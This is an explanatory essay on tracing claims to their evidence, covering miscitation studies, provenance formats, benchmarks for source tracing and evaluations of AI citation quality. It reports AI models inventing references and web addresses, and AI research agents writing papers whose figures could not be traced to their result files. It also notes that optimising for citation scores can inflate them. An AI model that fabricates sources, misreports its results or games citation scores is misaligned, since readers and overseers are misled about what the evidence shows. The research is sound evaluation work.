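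The wording of the claims changed along the way. In 9% of paths, a qualified claim became a flat one. For example, one document gave irrigation's share as 40% and cited a source that put it at 40–45%. The reverse happened in about 8% of paths, so authors were careless in both directions. Some authors changed the meaning by turning 70% of water *withdrawn* into 70% of water *consumed*, although much of the water that farms withdraw flows back and others can use it.

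### Recalculating the figures

Reaching data doesn't settle the matter either. Aquastat's figures on irrigated grain cover 47 countries, none of them in Europe or the Americas, and almost all are values carried over since 1995. So Puy and colleagues recalculated both numbers from other datasets and models. For grain they used

$$p = 100 \times \frac{y_{\text{irr}}\, a_{\text{irr}}}{y_{\text{irr}}\, a_{\text{irr}} + y_{\text{non}}\, a_{\text{non}}}$$

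where $p$ is the percentage of grain grown with irrigation, $y$ is the yield in tonnes per hectare and $a$ is the area, for irrigated and non-irrigated land. They drew each input many times from the range of published estimates and calculated $p$ each time.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the area of non-irrigated farmland, for which published estimates range from 700 million to 1,600 million hectares. Mid-range values for wheat are 4.5 tonnes per hectare on 350 million irrigated hectares and 3.5 tonnes per hectare on the rest. With these values, irrigation's share is 39% using the low estimate for non-irrigated land and 22% using the high estimate.

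Across the simulations, the share for wheat and maize ranged from 18% to 50%, and four in five results were below 40%. Irrigation's share of water withdrawals ranged from 45% to 90%, with 95% of results between 70% and 85%. The 40% figure therefore looks too high for grain, while 70% is near the bottom of the most common results for water. These proportions depend on how the researchers chose to sample the published estimates, so they aren't probabilities that the figures are right. The grain calculation also covers only wheat and maize, whereas the original claim is about all crops.

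### A trail that reaches data, and one that never does

In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter from two Boston researchers who had examined the files of 39,946 hospital patients. Of these patients, 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. The researchers found four well-documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of addiction, and concluded that addiction was rare in such patients.

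Four Toronto researchers found 608 citations of the letter up to March 2017, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*. Of these, 72% used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 81% didn't mention that the letter's patients were in hospital. One article from 1998 described a group of pain patients as "literally at no risk for addiction."

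The letter would count as a source of data under Greenberg's and Puy's methods of sorting endpoints, so a path that ended there would look sound. The problem is the inference from hospital patients to people who take opioids at home for months or years. The Toronto researchers believe this pattern of citation contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' fears about long-term prescribing. Citation counts can't show how much it contributed, and the crisis had other causes, including a manufacturer's false claims about the risks of its drug.

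Peer review offers limited protection against such errors. For *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 reviewers of computer science papers and examined six conference guidelines. The reviewers checked only some citations and considered the task a low priority, and none of the guidelines explained how to judge whether a citation supports its claim. Reviewers now also have to watch for references that language models invented.

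Researchers couldn't trace the claim that 300 to 400 US physicians die by suicide each year back to data. Leung, Kuhn and Dumontier (2022), in *Representing Physician Suicide Claims as Nanopublications*, collected 49 documents and web pages that made the claim or that others had cited for it. Twelve had no citation links to the rest. All the other citation trails ended in a page that gave no source, didn't contain the claim or couldn't be checked.

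One 2019 article, for example, cited a charity's website and a literature review. The website didn't contain the claim. The review cited a page that gave no source, on the medical news site Medscape. One archived version of that page called the number "reliably estimated", while another described an accurate estimate as impossible.

### Formats for recording claims

Leung and colleagues recorded each document as a nanopublication, a small machine-readable record with three parts: an assertion, its provenance, and details of the record itself, such as its creator and date. In their version, the assertion held the document's claim about physician suicide and the citations given for it. Software could link the records into a graph. Because every record has a permanent address and a digital signature, other researchers can check it or build on it without repeating the work.

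A nanopublication can show that someone made a claim and where, but it normally has no place for the evidence. *Micropublications* (Clark, Ciccarese and Goble, 2014) illustrates why this matters with the statement that mosquitoes transmit malaria. Today the statement alone is enough for most purposes, but in the late nineteenth century it was an open question, and a scientist would have needed the observations behind it to decide whether to believe it.

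Their alternative, the micropublication, can be as small as a statement and its author. It can also include the data, methods, interpretations and cited claims that support the statement, along with any challenges to it. Links of support connect these parts in a graph that can extend through several papers to the original evidence. The claims can stay in ordinary language, so they can keep qualifications such as "in hospital patients". The micropublication is a much better template for a model that has to report a dependency chain.

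With either format, someone still has to fill in the records. Clark and colleagues note that earlier attempts at structured summaries faltered because authors want to publish their claims and have little incentive to formalise them. Eight years later, Leung and colleagues found that medical publishing still had not widely adopted nanopublications.

### What a citation graph can't show

A claim can be true even if its citations don't lead to evidence. The citations for the 70% figure for water support it poorly, yet it falls within the recalculated range. Puy and colleagues found publications from 1974 and 1990 that had calculated roughly the same figure, but no document in the network cites them. Researchers have estimated suicide rates among physicians since at least 1968, but Leung and colleagues left those studies out because they were examining only the claim about yearly deaths. Greenberg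 makes the same point about his own work, which tested how a belief spread and included no experiment on whether it was true. So when a model follows a claim's citations and finds no support, it should report that it found none in those citations and then look for evidence elsewhere.

Citations are also an incomplete record of influence. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* concerns authors who learn about an original paper from a second paper and then cite only the original. The citation graph links them directly to the original and omits the paper that shaped their understanding. As with language models, the source that supports a claim can differ from the source the writer relied on. Numbers can also spread through talks, lectures and conversation, which citation graphs don't record. Puy and colleagues think L'vovich's book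 probably did little to spread the 40% figure, because only one document cites it, but his estimate could still have spread by word of mouth.

The graph also depends on choices about what to include. Puy and colleagues counted a citation only if it appeared in the sentence with the claim or directly after it. They added documents they found through citations, but Duyx and colleagues chose not to, because that would over-represent cited articles. People can also disagree about whether finding the protein in a "few fibres" confirms a claim or weakens it.

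Tracing claims back to their evidence takes a lot of reading. One person extracted all the data for the physician-suicide network, which has only 49 records. To trace two numbers, the researchers in the irrigation study had to check more than 6,800 references, with software or by close reading, before they could sort the endpoints. Automatic detection of miscitation could greatly reduce this work, provided that the software can distinguish a supporting passage from a dead end.

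## Can a model reconstruct where a claim came from?

Before researchers can have a model trace a claim to its sources, they have to define a task that can be graded. The input is a claim and a place to search, either a fixed set of documents or the open web. The output is a graph of sources and the links between them. The ground truth is the real graph, as far as anyone knows it.

Researchers usually grade such output by precision, the share of the model's links that are real, and recall, the share of the real links that the model found. The F1 score combines the two:

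$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The company's branch of the migraine graph has four links between documents, one from the trial report to the press release and one from the release to each of the three articles. Suppose a model finds the three links to the articles, misses the one from the trial report, and wrongly links the hospital's paper to one of the articles. Its precision and recall are both 75%, so its F1 score is 0.75. The score would be the same if the model had instead found the link from the trial report and missed one of the links to the articles. But missing the trial report is worse for the user, because all three articles rest on that trial, while a missed article only passes on what the press release said.

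### An early definition and its test

Zhang and colleagues were the first to define such a graph formally for claims in ordinary language. Each node pairs a source with a statement it made, and labelled links show how one statement influenced another. A later statement may be identical to an earlier one, paraphrase it, follow from it logically, or merely be motivated by it, as when a website denies a rumour.

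Their main example is a rumour that Facebook would start charging its users. The fact-checking site Snopes traced it to National Report, a fake news site, which said that Facebook could cease to exist unless it dealt with its rising costs. That statement doesn't mention fees, so a search for statements matching the rumour could easily miss its role.

Their software first searched for sentences similar to the claim, using only material published before the article. It then identified who had made each statement, either the writer or someone the writer named. Finally, it merged different names for the same source, such as "NY Post" and "nypost.com", and labelled the links.

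In the second step, the software turned each candidate name into a sentence such as "National Report claims that Facebook will charge users", and an entailment model checked whether the passage supported it. On 535 annotated documents, this method reached an F1 score of 0.76, compared with 0.40 for a model that marked the source's name directly in the text.

These scores cover only the naming of sources within a passage. Zhang and colleagues didn't grade whole graphs, but they did test whether the graphs helped software judge 495 claims from the website FactCheck.org. Verdicts were more accurate when only the sources with no incoming links voted on a claim than when every article voted.

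That rule is meant to prevent over-counting, but it works only if the software finds every link. If the three journalists never mention the press release, their articles have no incoming links and get three votes in total. Zhang and colleagues left the influence of uncited sources to future work.

### Matching sentences to documents

In an easier version of the task, the model is given all the documents and must identify which of their sentences a text came from. *TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on this. For each sentence of a text, such as a summary of several news stories, the model had to list the source sentences and say how the text used them. The options were quotation, compression (a paraphrase or summary), inference, and a fourth category for cases such as denials. For example, George Harrison's age when his first solo album came out would be an inference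 from two dates.

The benchmark contains 4,388 English and 811 Chinese sentences, based on news, government reports, scientific papers, meetings and conversations. Three search programs picked candidate source sentences and GPT-4o proposed labels. Eight graduate students then corrected the labels and looked for missing sources, which took about 510 hours. Zhu and colleagues measured the students' agreement by Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.60 to 0.74 for the source sentences and 0.49 to 0.62 for the type of relation, so people find the second judgement harder too.

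Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best overall score, 51 out of 100, after search programs had narrowed down the candidates. That score averages about 64 for finding the right sentences and 39 for naming the relation. Without the search step, Gemini scored below 10, while GPT-4o scored 45 without it and 49 with it. Length was part of the difficulty, since only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 still did passably when models had to read 32,000-token sources directly. But the search step also had an advantage, because the same search programs had picked the candidates for the labels.

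The most common errors involved compression. With the search step, GPT-4o labelled 311 of 672 inferences as compression, and it labelled only 299 of the 672 correctly. Wrongly labelling an inference as compression is a serious mistake in a dependency chain, because it presents a conclusion someone added as if it only summarized the source. The news headline about the migraine drug, for instance, would pass as a summary of the trials.

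These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. The benchmark also contains no invented statements, so it doesn't test whether a model can recognise that a sentence has no source in the documents. *GenProve* (2026) uses similar labels for a related task, in which the model links each sentence of its answer to its sources as it writes.

### Following a trail from document to document

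On the open web, a model tracing a claim has to find each document in the chain. The most ambitious attempt so far traces language models rather than news or science. Developers now use existing models to write and filter training data and to grade other models' answers, so a new model can depend on older ones that are not listed in its own documentation. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) presents ModSleuth, a system that uncovers these dependencies and runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

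ModSleuth starts with a model's official documents, including its technical report, code and model card (a public page describing the model). It lists every model and dataset mentioned in these documents and identifies which mentions refer to the same thing. If a paper mentions only "Olmo 3 32B" and several versions exist, ModSleuth records that name without choosing a version. It then records the dependencies as links, each with a description and supporting excerpts from the documents, and rejects any link without evidence. It flags conflicts between documents for review, then repeats the process for each model and dataset it has found.

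Deciding what counts as a link also took some work. A direct dependency affects a model's training, even through several intermediate steps. An indirect dependency, such as a model used for evaluation, influences the developers' decisions without entering training. Works that the developers only mention or use for comparison don't count. Anyone tracing a news story would have to make similar decisions, such as whether an editor's choice of topic counts as an influence.

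Adhikesaven and colleagues wanted to grade ModSleuth against graphs made by hand, but they couldn't produce a reasonably complete graph even after many hours on a single model. Instead, they counted the links that Claude Sonnet 4.6 could verify by reading the cited pages and searching the web. The comparison systems received the task in a single prompt.

| Model traced | ModSleuth | Best result among the other systems |
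|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 305 | 91 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 613 | 156 |
| SmolLM3 | 98 | 77 |
| DR Tulu | 44 | 46 |

In total, ModSleuth found 1,060 verified links, while the best single competitor, GPT-5.5 Pro, found 314. Nearly all of this advantage came from the two models with the most complicated training data. For DR Tulu, tracing beyond the model's direct links raised ModSleuth's count only from 42 to 44.

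The count measures how much a system finds, but without a complete graph, there is no way to measure how much it misses. The tracer and the verifier are both built on Claude models, so they may misread the same page in the same way. ModSleuth can also find only what developers disclose, so a secretive developer's model will appear to depend on less than an open developer's model. This makes comparisons between models risky.

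Even the developers did not know about some of the longer trails. The main paper on DR Tulu, a research agent from the Allen Institute for AI, describes training data generated by OpenAI models. Its appendix also mentions data from a tool called ScholarQA, whose code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. Adhikesaven and colleagues therefore trace DR Tulu to Claude. That inference is reasonable, but someone may have changed the default, so a careful report would say that the link rests on a default setting.

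### Checking links that already exist

In scientific papers, citations already link many claims to their sources, but some of these links are wrong. A model can help by checking whether each cited paper supports the sentence that cites it.

A claim is often hard to trace to its source because the sentence containing it also makes other claims. In the invented sentence "Migraine costs employers billions, and since the new drug halves migraine days [12], clinics should offer it first," source 12 is cited only for the claim that the drug halves migraine days. If software searches the cited paper for the whole sentence, it may return passages about costs or clinics, or mark the citation as wrong because the paper doesn't discuss employers.

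In *Understanding before verifying*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) first had GPT-5-mini rewrite such sentences. It cut each sentence down to what the citation covers, made the cited study the subject, and combined the remaining points into one sentence. In this example, the rewrite would be "The study found that the drug halves migraine days." GPT-5-mini then searched the full text of the cited paper for evidence, and a classifier decided whether the citation was accurate or contained a minor or major error.

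Three experts labelled 1,444 citations, mostly from papers in library and information science, for training and testing. They counted a citation as a major error if the cited paper was unrelated, didn't discuss the point, contradicted it, or gave different figures or interpretations. A claim that went further than its source was a minor error.

He and colleagues tested 18 classifiers on 144 of the citations. They averaged the F1 scores for the three labels so that the rarer errors counted as much as accurate citations. Rewriting the sentence raised the average score from 0.44 to 0.56 for the nine smaller, specially trained classifiers and from 0.47 to 0.56 for the nine large language models. The best automatic score was 0.69, while GPT-5-mini reached 0.75 when people rewrote the sentence and chose the evidence, so finding the right passage isn't the only difficulty.

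Most of the improvement came from better evidence. GPT-5-mini found 50% of the passages the experts had selected with the original sentence and 64% with the rewritten one. Rewriting also helped a conventional search program find more of them, but the classifiers did hardly any better with the passages it found.

The process costs a little over one cent per citation, so checking the roughly 6,800 references in the irrigation study would cost about $80 if the software could obtain the papers. That is cheap enough to be useful for screening, even if the process makes many mistakes.

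I would be more worried about the labels if the software had to work without human review.

The 1980 letter reported that addiction was rare among the hospital patients it covered, so citing it as evidence about people who take opioids at home would probably count as a minor error, despite the possible consequences. The rewriting step carries a related risk because it removes generalisations that the citing author has added. If the author attributed one of these to the source, the classifier will check a weaker claim than the one readers saw.

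Neither step looks beyond the cited paper. *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes the citing sentence and the cited paper, then collects the papers that the cited paper cites. It keeps up to ten whose text is most similar to the claim. A language model, Qwen3-8B, checks each step for changes in meaning, then gives an explanation, a severity score for the miscitation and a confidence level. Because this is slow, Wu and colleagues also trained a smaller network on the citation graph to imitate the language model's reasoning. The smaller network runs about 100 times as fast as the full procedure.

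They compared the system with eight others on three datasets. Its F1 scores were 0.92, 0.82 and 0.83, against 0.86, 0.80 and 0.79 for the best competitor on each. Without the extra step back, the first score fell to 0.84 and the third to 0.79. However, the first dataset's test set has only 50 citations, so a few of them could account for much of the difference.

The extra papers also have to be relevant. When another language model, GLM4-9B, received them without the similarity filter, its score on the third dataset fell from 0.76 to 0.68, below its score with the cited paper alone. These tests grade only the final decision, so they don't show whether the system found the claim's origin.

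An accurate citation can also reveal little about whether the citing author agrees, which is why Greenberg had sorted his citations by hand. In *Reading Between the Citations*, Ding, Rodríguez Méndez and Omran (2026) automated a similar job for 127 papers on a computer vision problem. For each pair of papers, Qwen3-Max read every paragraph in which one cited the other. It wrote down the claim and labelled it as criticism, adoption, a performance comparison or a neutral mention, with more than one label where needed.

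The resulting network has 8,260 claims, of which 4,206 are neutral and 723 critical. One of the researchers labelled 150 passages by hand, and the model's labels matched exactly for 85% of them. The model had a slight tendency to label neutral mentions as opinions. Agreement might have been lower with an independent annotator, since the only human annotator was a researcher who used the same instructions as the model.

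Such a network lets a user ask for every criticism of a paper, which an ordinary citation graph can't supply. For the muscle disease, it might have shown how rarely anyone cited the critical findings. But it wouldn't show which papers shared patients, because using a paper's method and repeating its data can both count as adoption.

### Where the correct answers come from

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace the evidence behind AI agents' work, finds that existing benchmarks mainly score whether sources support an answer. Annotators can judge support by reading the answer and its sources, but to grade an agent that has to find a claim's primary source, they need to know where the claim came from.

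Some records already show where a claim came from. Trial registries give each clinical trial a number, so two papers with the same number report the same trial. A news agency's byline shows that a newspaper took a story from the agency. Version histories, such as those of Wikipedia articles and computer code, show when a sentence appeared and who added it. But older trials may have no number, newspapers can drop a byline when they rewrite a story, and a version history doesn't show what the editor had been reading.

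Files left over from automated work may also show where a claim came from. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) used them to check papers written by nine AI research agents. A strict checker tried to trace each numerical claim in a paper back to the agent's result files. It succeeded for 76% and 63% of the claims by two OpenAI agents, but for only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven.

The numbers were usually in the files. For one of the seven, Opus 5.5, 99% of the values occurred somewhere in its files, yet the checker could trace only 14% of its claims. A match doesn't establish where a number came from, because a file may contain the same value for another reason. An AI judge that read the papers rated Opus 5.5 almost as highly for integrity as one of the two OpenAI agents, so the judge's score did little to reveal the problem.

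Researchers can also create the documents themselves. They could write two trial reports, have a model turn one into a press release and the release into thirty articles, and record every step. They would then have a full graph of which document came from which, and could vary one thing at a time, such as how heavily the articles paraphrase the release. They could also remove the trial report and see whether a model says that a source is missing or calls the press release the origin. Invented documents are tidier than real ones, though, so a good test would combine them with cases from registries and newsrooms.

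### When the origin stays uncertain

Uncited borrowing is hard to trace because there is no link to follow. Software that detects copied news can compare the wording of two articles, but a thorough paraphrase removes much of that evidence. Unusual details survive paraphrase more often, so if an article mentions 300 adults, its writer probably relied on the company's trial, directly or indirectly. If the article says only that the drug halves migraine days, the claim could come from either trial, and a model should name both.

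Several origins can also be equally good answers. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) looks for a minimal set of passages that accounts for a model's answer. In its example, the answer to a question about police officers has several such sets, because the same names appear in an internal affairs report, a court report and an incident summary. Any one of these sets is enough to check the answer. But the three documents may not be independent, and the one the model found may not have come first.

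Dates help, since a document can't derive from one that didn't yet exist. But the earliest document in a collection may not be the origin, because earlier ones may not have been kept. *Source Detection in Complex Networks* (2026), which covers the spread of posts on social platforms, requires researchers to define an origin relative to the period they can observe. It also warns about methods that favour the best-connected candidates. The same caution applies to citations. Aquastat is the most cited source for the irrigation figures, but L'vovich's much less cited book is older.

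A document's own account of its origin may also be false. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the origin a text claims from one that someone has authenticated outside the text. If an honest sender and a forger could both have written the same words, no model can tell from the words alone which of them did. A digital signature can show who sent a document, because a forger doesn't have the key, but it can't show whether the sender copied the contents from someone else.

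Finally, some pages disappear or sit behind paywalls. A benchmark should include such cases and give a model credit for stopping at the last source it can reach, because if only named origins earn credit, a model scores best by always naming one.

### A trace by hand

One of ModSleuth's findings concerns SmolLM3, a small language model from Hugging Face. Its model card doesn't name Meta's Llama models as a source, but suppose a user asks whether SmolLM3 depends on them.

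The SmolLM3 card lists FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, among the training data. FineMath has its own card, which explains that a classifier selected the pages. The classifier has a card too, and according to this one, its developers trained it on ratings of educational value from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The next step would be to ask what Llama learned from, but Meta hasn't released the training data. An honest report could read:

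A model can indirectly reconstruct where a claim came from. SmolLM3 was trained partly on FineMath, a dataset of web pages chosen by a classifier that learned from Llama-3-70B-Instruct's ratings. Public cards for the model, dataset and classifier document these links. The trail shows that Llama helped select the pages, not that it wrote them. It stops at Llama because Meta has not released Llama's training data. There may be other trails that the developers did not document.

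A model that read only the first model card would have answered no. One that reported only the start and end of the trail might have said that SmolLM3 "comes from Llama", which suggests that Hugging Face copied Llama's weights or trained SmolLM3 on text that Llama generated.

The user may want to know because Meta's licence for Llama 3 forbids using its output to improve most other language models. Whether that rule covers ratings for a classifier is a question of interpretation, which Adhikesaven and colleagues leave open. The model can report the trail and the wording of the licence, but more documents about SmolLM3's data wouldn't settle the legal question.

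The wording of the report also depends on what the model has read. *DUET* (2026) includes instructions for a research agent to call a figure "confirmed" only if it has read the figure in a primary source. Otherwise, the agent must name the secondary source or call the figure unverified. By that standard, a model can cite all three cards directly if it has opened them. If it has read only the ModSleuth paper, it should attribute the links to Adhikesaven and colleagues and say that it hasn't seen the cards.

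## How are a model's citations scored?

The last link in a dependency chain, from a cited source to the sentence that cites it, is the easiest to grade because a rater needs only the sentence and the source. Software can approximate the rater's judgments fairly well. Most published citation scores measure only this link.

### Attribution to identified sources

Rashkin and colleagues turned their "According to P, s" test into a rating procedure called attributable to identified sources, or AIS. Raters first read the model's text without the source and say whether they understand all of it. Then they see the source and say whether it supports everything in the text. One unsupported part or altered detail fails the whole text. The source stays hidden at first because raters who can see it tend to use it to fill gaps in unclear writing.

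Five raters judged each text. Any two of them agreed on whether the source supported the text 88% to 92% of the time, depending on the task. Two of the researchers also rated 50 texts from each of two tasks, and the raters agreed with them 86% of the time on news summaries and 78% on answers to questions. The researchers tended to be stricter. Most disagreements about answers arose because the answer and the source named someone differently, such as by full name in one and surname in the other.

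Copying the source is an easy way to get a high AIS score. Raters found full support for 99% of the summaries that software assembled from an article's own sentences, but for only 54% of the highlights that journalists published with the articles. Rating is also slow. Even practised raters took more than four minutes per summary.

### Citation recall and precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues automated this kind of rating in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), with a benchmark called ALCE. A system answers questions using a large collection of 100-word passages and cites up to three passages per sentence. An entailment model then checks the citations and produces two scores.

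Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited passages, read together, fully support. A sentence with no citation scores zero. (Unlike recall for a source graph, citation recall doesn't measure how much the model found, so a model can score 100% and still miss most of the relevant sources.)

Citation precision is the share of citations that earn credit. A citation earns credit if its sentence has full support and the citation isn't irrelevant. Let $\phi(C, s)$ be 1 if the passages $C$ together support the sentence $s$, and 0 otherwise. A citation $c$ is irrelevant if

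$$\phi(\{c\}, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1$$

In words, the passage can't support the sentence alone, and the other passages still support it without that one. Here is an invented answer about the migraine drug, with four sentences and six citations:

| Sentence | Cited passages | Full support? | Citations with credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the company's trial, patients on the drug averaged four migraine days a month. | Trial report | Yes | 1 of 1 |
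| The company's and the hospital's trials included 500 adults in total. | Trial report, hospital's paper | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| The hospital's patients had fewer migraine days on the drug than on a placebo. | Hospital's paper, treatment guideline | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| The drug halves migraine days in children. | News article | No | 0 of 1 |

Citation recall is 3/4, or 75%, and citation precision is 4/6, or 67%. Neither trial document gives the total of 500, but the sentence needs both for support, so both citations count as precise. The guideline never mentions the drug, so removing the guideline citation changes nothing, and it doesn't count as precise. The news article doesn't mention children, so the sentence citing it fails on recall and the citation fails on precision.

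The rule handles partial support badly. If one passage supports a whole sentence and another supports half of it, the rule counts the second as irrelevant, even though a reader might find it useful. ALCE's scores are still used, and *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) adapts them to sources that aren't only text.

### Replacing the human raters

Gao and colleagues compared their entailment model with human raters. The two agreed on 85% of judgements for citation recall (kappa 0.70) and 78% for citation precision (kappa 0.53).

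The entailment model's errors largely cancelled out in the averages. On one dataset, raters gave ChatGPT's answers a citation recall of 74.7%, and the entailment model gave them 75.3%. The automatic scores are therefore better for comparing systems than for deciding whether a particular citation is sound.

The scorer's averages diverged from the human averages when the system used the scorer to choose its answers. ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question, and the scorer, an entailment model, picked the one with the highest citation recall. Recall rose by 8.6 points when measured by the entailment model, but by only 4.6 in the human ratings. Using citation scores as training rewards could likewise raise the scores more than it improves the citations.

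Many newer tests use a general language model as the judge, so the wording of its instructions sets the standard. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) counts a passage as relevant if it supports "some key points" of the statement, and as irrelevant if the two are "almost unrelated". By that standard, the news article could count as a relevant source for the sentence about children.

In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 and two people rated the support for 50 claims on a five-point scale. When the two people disagreed with each other or with GPT-5.4, the scores usually differed by one point.

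They also graded whether models cited the right passage within a document. On biomedical questions, a small model, Qwen3-8B, had an F1 score of 58 for choosing documents and 6 for quoting the supporting passages. Copying errors account for some of this gap, since the quoting score rose to 24 when software replaced inexact quotations with the closest text in the document.

### References that don't exist

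The most basic citation error is to cite something that doesn't exist. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 areas of computer science. Software searched bibliographic databases and the web for every title and counted a reference as invented if it found no close match. The researchers checked 400 of these by hand and found that the software was right about 392.

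The share of references that were invented ranged from 14% for DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. It was 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, 51% for GPT-5 and 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Turning on web search and step-by-step reasoning made no consistent difference. The models came out between December 2024 and September 2025, so these rates may not hold for current models.

The task also encourages models to invent references, since they must supply a set number without any particular claim to support. Xu and colleagues treat the rates as a baseline for comparing models, not as an estimate for everyday use. Invalid references are much rarer in published work. Of 56,381 papers from eight computer science conferences, 1.07% contained at least one reference that was untraceable or had seriously wrong details. The share averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and reached 1.61% in 2025. One such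 reference appeared in 16 papers, presumably because authors copied it from each other.

Models were also bad at spotting these references. Given 50 valid and 50 invalid references, they classified an average of 38% correctly, even with web search. Random guessing would score about 50%, so something about the test probably misled them.

Web addresses are easier to check. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the addresses that ten older systems had cited. They counted an address as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had no copy. By that rule, the systems invented 3% to 13% of their addresses, although some of these may have led to real pages that the archive never saved.

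Two of the ten models were deep-research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports. Together they invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. This difference reflects Gemini 2.5 Pro's agent more than deep research in general, because that agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the two agents' addresses and invented 13.3% of its own. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary models.

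This error is also the easiest to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program to check web addresses before finishing their answers, and the share of links confirmed broken fell below 1%. The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, partly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors.

### Real pages that don't support the claim

A working link to a page on the right topic can still fail to support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested for each of these separately. They had 14 models research questions on the web and write reports with citations. Software matched sentences to citations and checked the links. A language model then judged whether each page was on topic and whether it supported the specific facts in the sentence. These are the results for five of the models:

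| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |

In at least 46% of GPT-5.4's sentence–citation pairs, the cited page was relevant but failed the fact check. Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored below Opus 4.5.

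When Onweller and colleagues let models search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score for supported facts fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. Relevance stayed above 90% throughout. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources.

The scoring may exaggerate the problem, though. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier uncited sentence in that passage, including sentences the citation may not have been meant to cover. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures. I trust the gap between relevance and support more than the exact percentages.

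### Claims that go too far

Sometimes a source supports most of a claim, but the claim is slightly too strong or too broad. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ForceBench, a benchmark that tests whether judges notice. Each of its 198 items has one passage and two claims, one that the passage supports and one that goes too far. For the migraine drug, the supported claim might be "The drug halved migraine days in adults over twelve weeks" and the other might be "The drug halves migraine days."

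There are five kinds of exaggeration. A claim may present an association as a cause, a possibility as a certainty, a finding about one group as a general one, an old figure as a current one, or a range as an exact number. In one item, the estimate in the passage is that each Ebola patient infects about 1.5 to 2.0 others, and the exaggerated claim gives the number as 2.0.

A judge fails an item if it scores the exaggerated claim at least as high as the supported one. The failure rate over $N$ items is

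$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[s_i^{\text{exaggerated}} \ge s_i^{\text{supported}}\right]$$

where $s$ is the judge's score and the bracket counts as 1 when the condition holds. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash had a combined failure rate of 47% with an ordinary prompt about support. The rate fell to 24.5% when the prompt told them to check whether the claim was stronger than the evidence. Listing the five kinds of exaggeration brought no further reduction. With the ordinary prompt, judges were best at noticing when an association became a cause, and had more trouble with numbers, dates and expressions of doubt.

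A judge also fails when it ties the two claims by rejecting both, so the 47% isn't the share of exaggerated claims that judges would accept. A crude count of shared words failed only 33% of the time, probably in part because it seldom gives two claims exactly the same score. Wang and colleagues picked passages with limits that a claim could easily overstep, so the results don't measure how often ordinary answers exaggerate.

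### Audits of news answers

Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They did this for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a project of the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, and found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. DW, one of the broadcasters, reports that 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major factual errors.

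The 31% figure for sourcing problems includes missing attributions as well as wrong ones, so it isn't directly comparable with a citation precision score. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*.

The assistants had already improved by then. In the BBC's part of the audit, 37% of answers had a significant problem, down from 51% in its earlier study, according to the EBU. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* had also found that eight AI search engines were bad at citing news. These audits are more than a year old, but the EBU still quoted the 45% figure when it called for enforceable rules for AI companies in July 2026, as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports.

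A newer test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had more favourable results. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. AI summaries above search results did worse. But the test scored the answers, which can be right even when their citations are poor.

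### What a perfect score can hide

Suppose a model writes "The drug halves migraine days" and cites the three news articles. Each article makes exactly that claim, so citation recall and precision are both 100%. Another model writes the same sentence but cites the company's trial report and the hospital's paper. A strict judge could fail this answer because the trials tested the drug only in adults and only for twelve weeks. The first model would then score higher because the journalists left out those limits.

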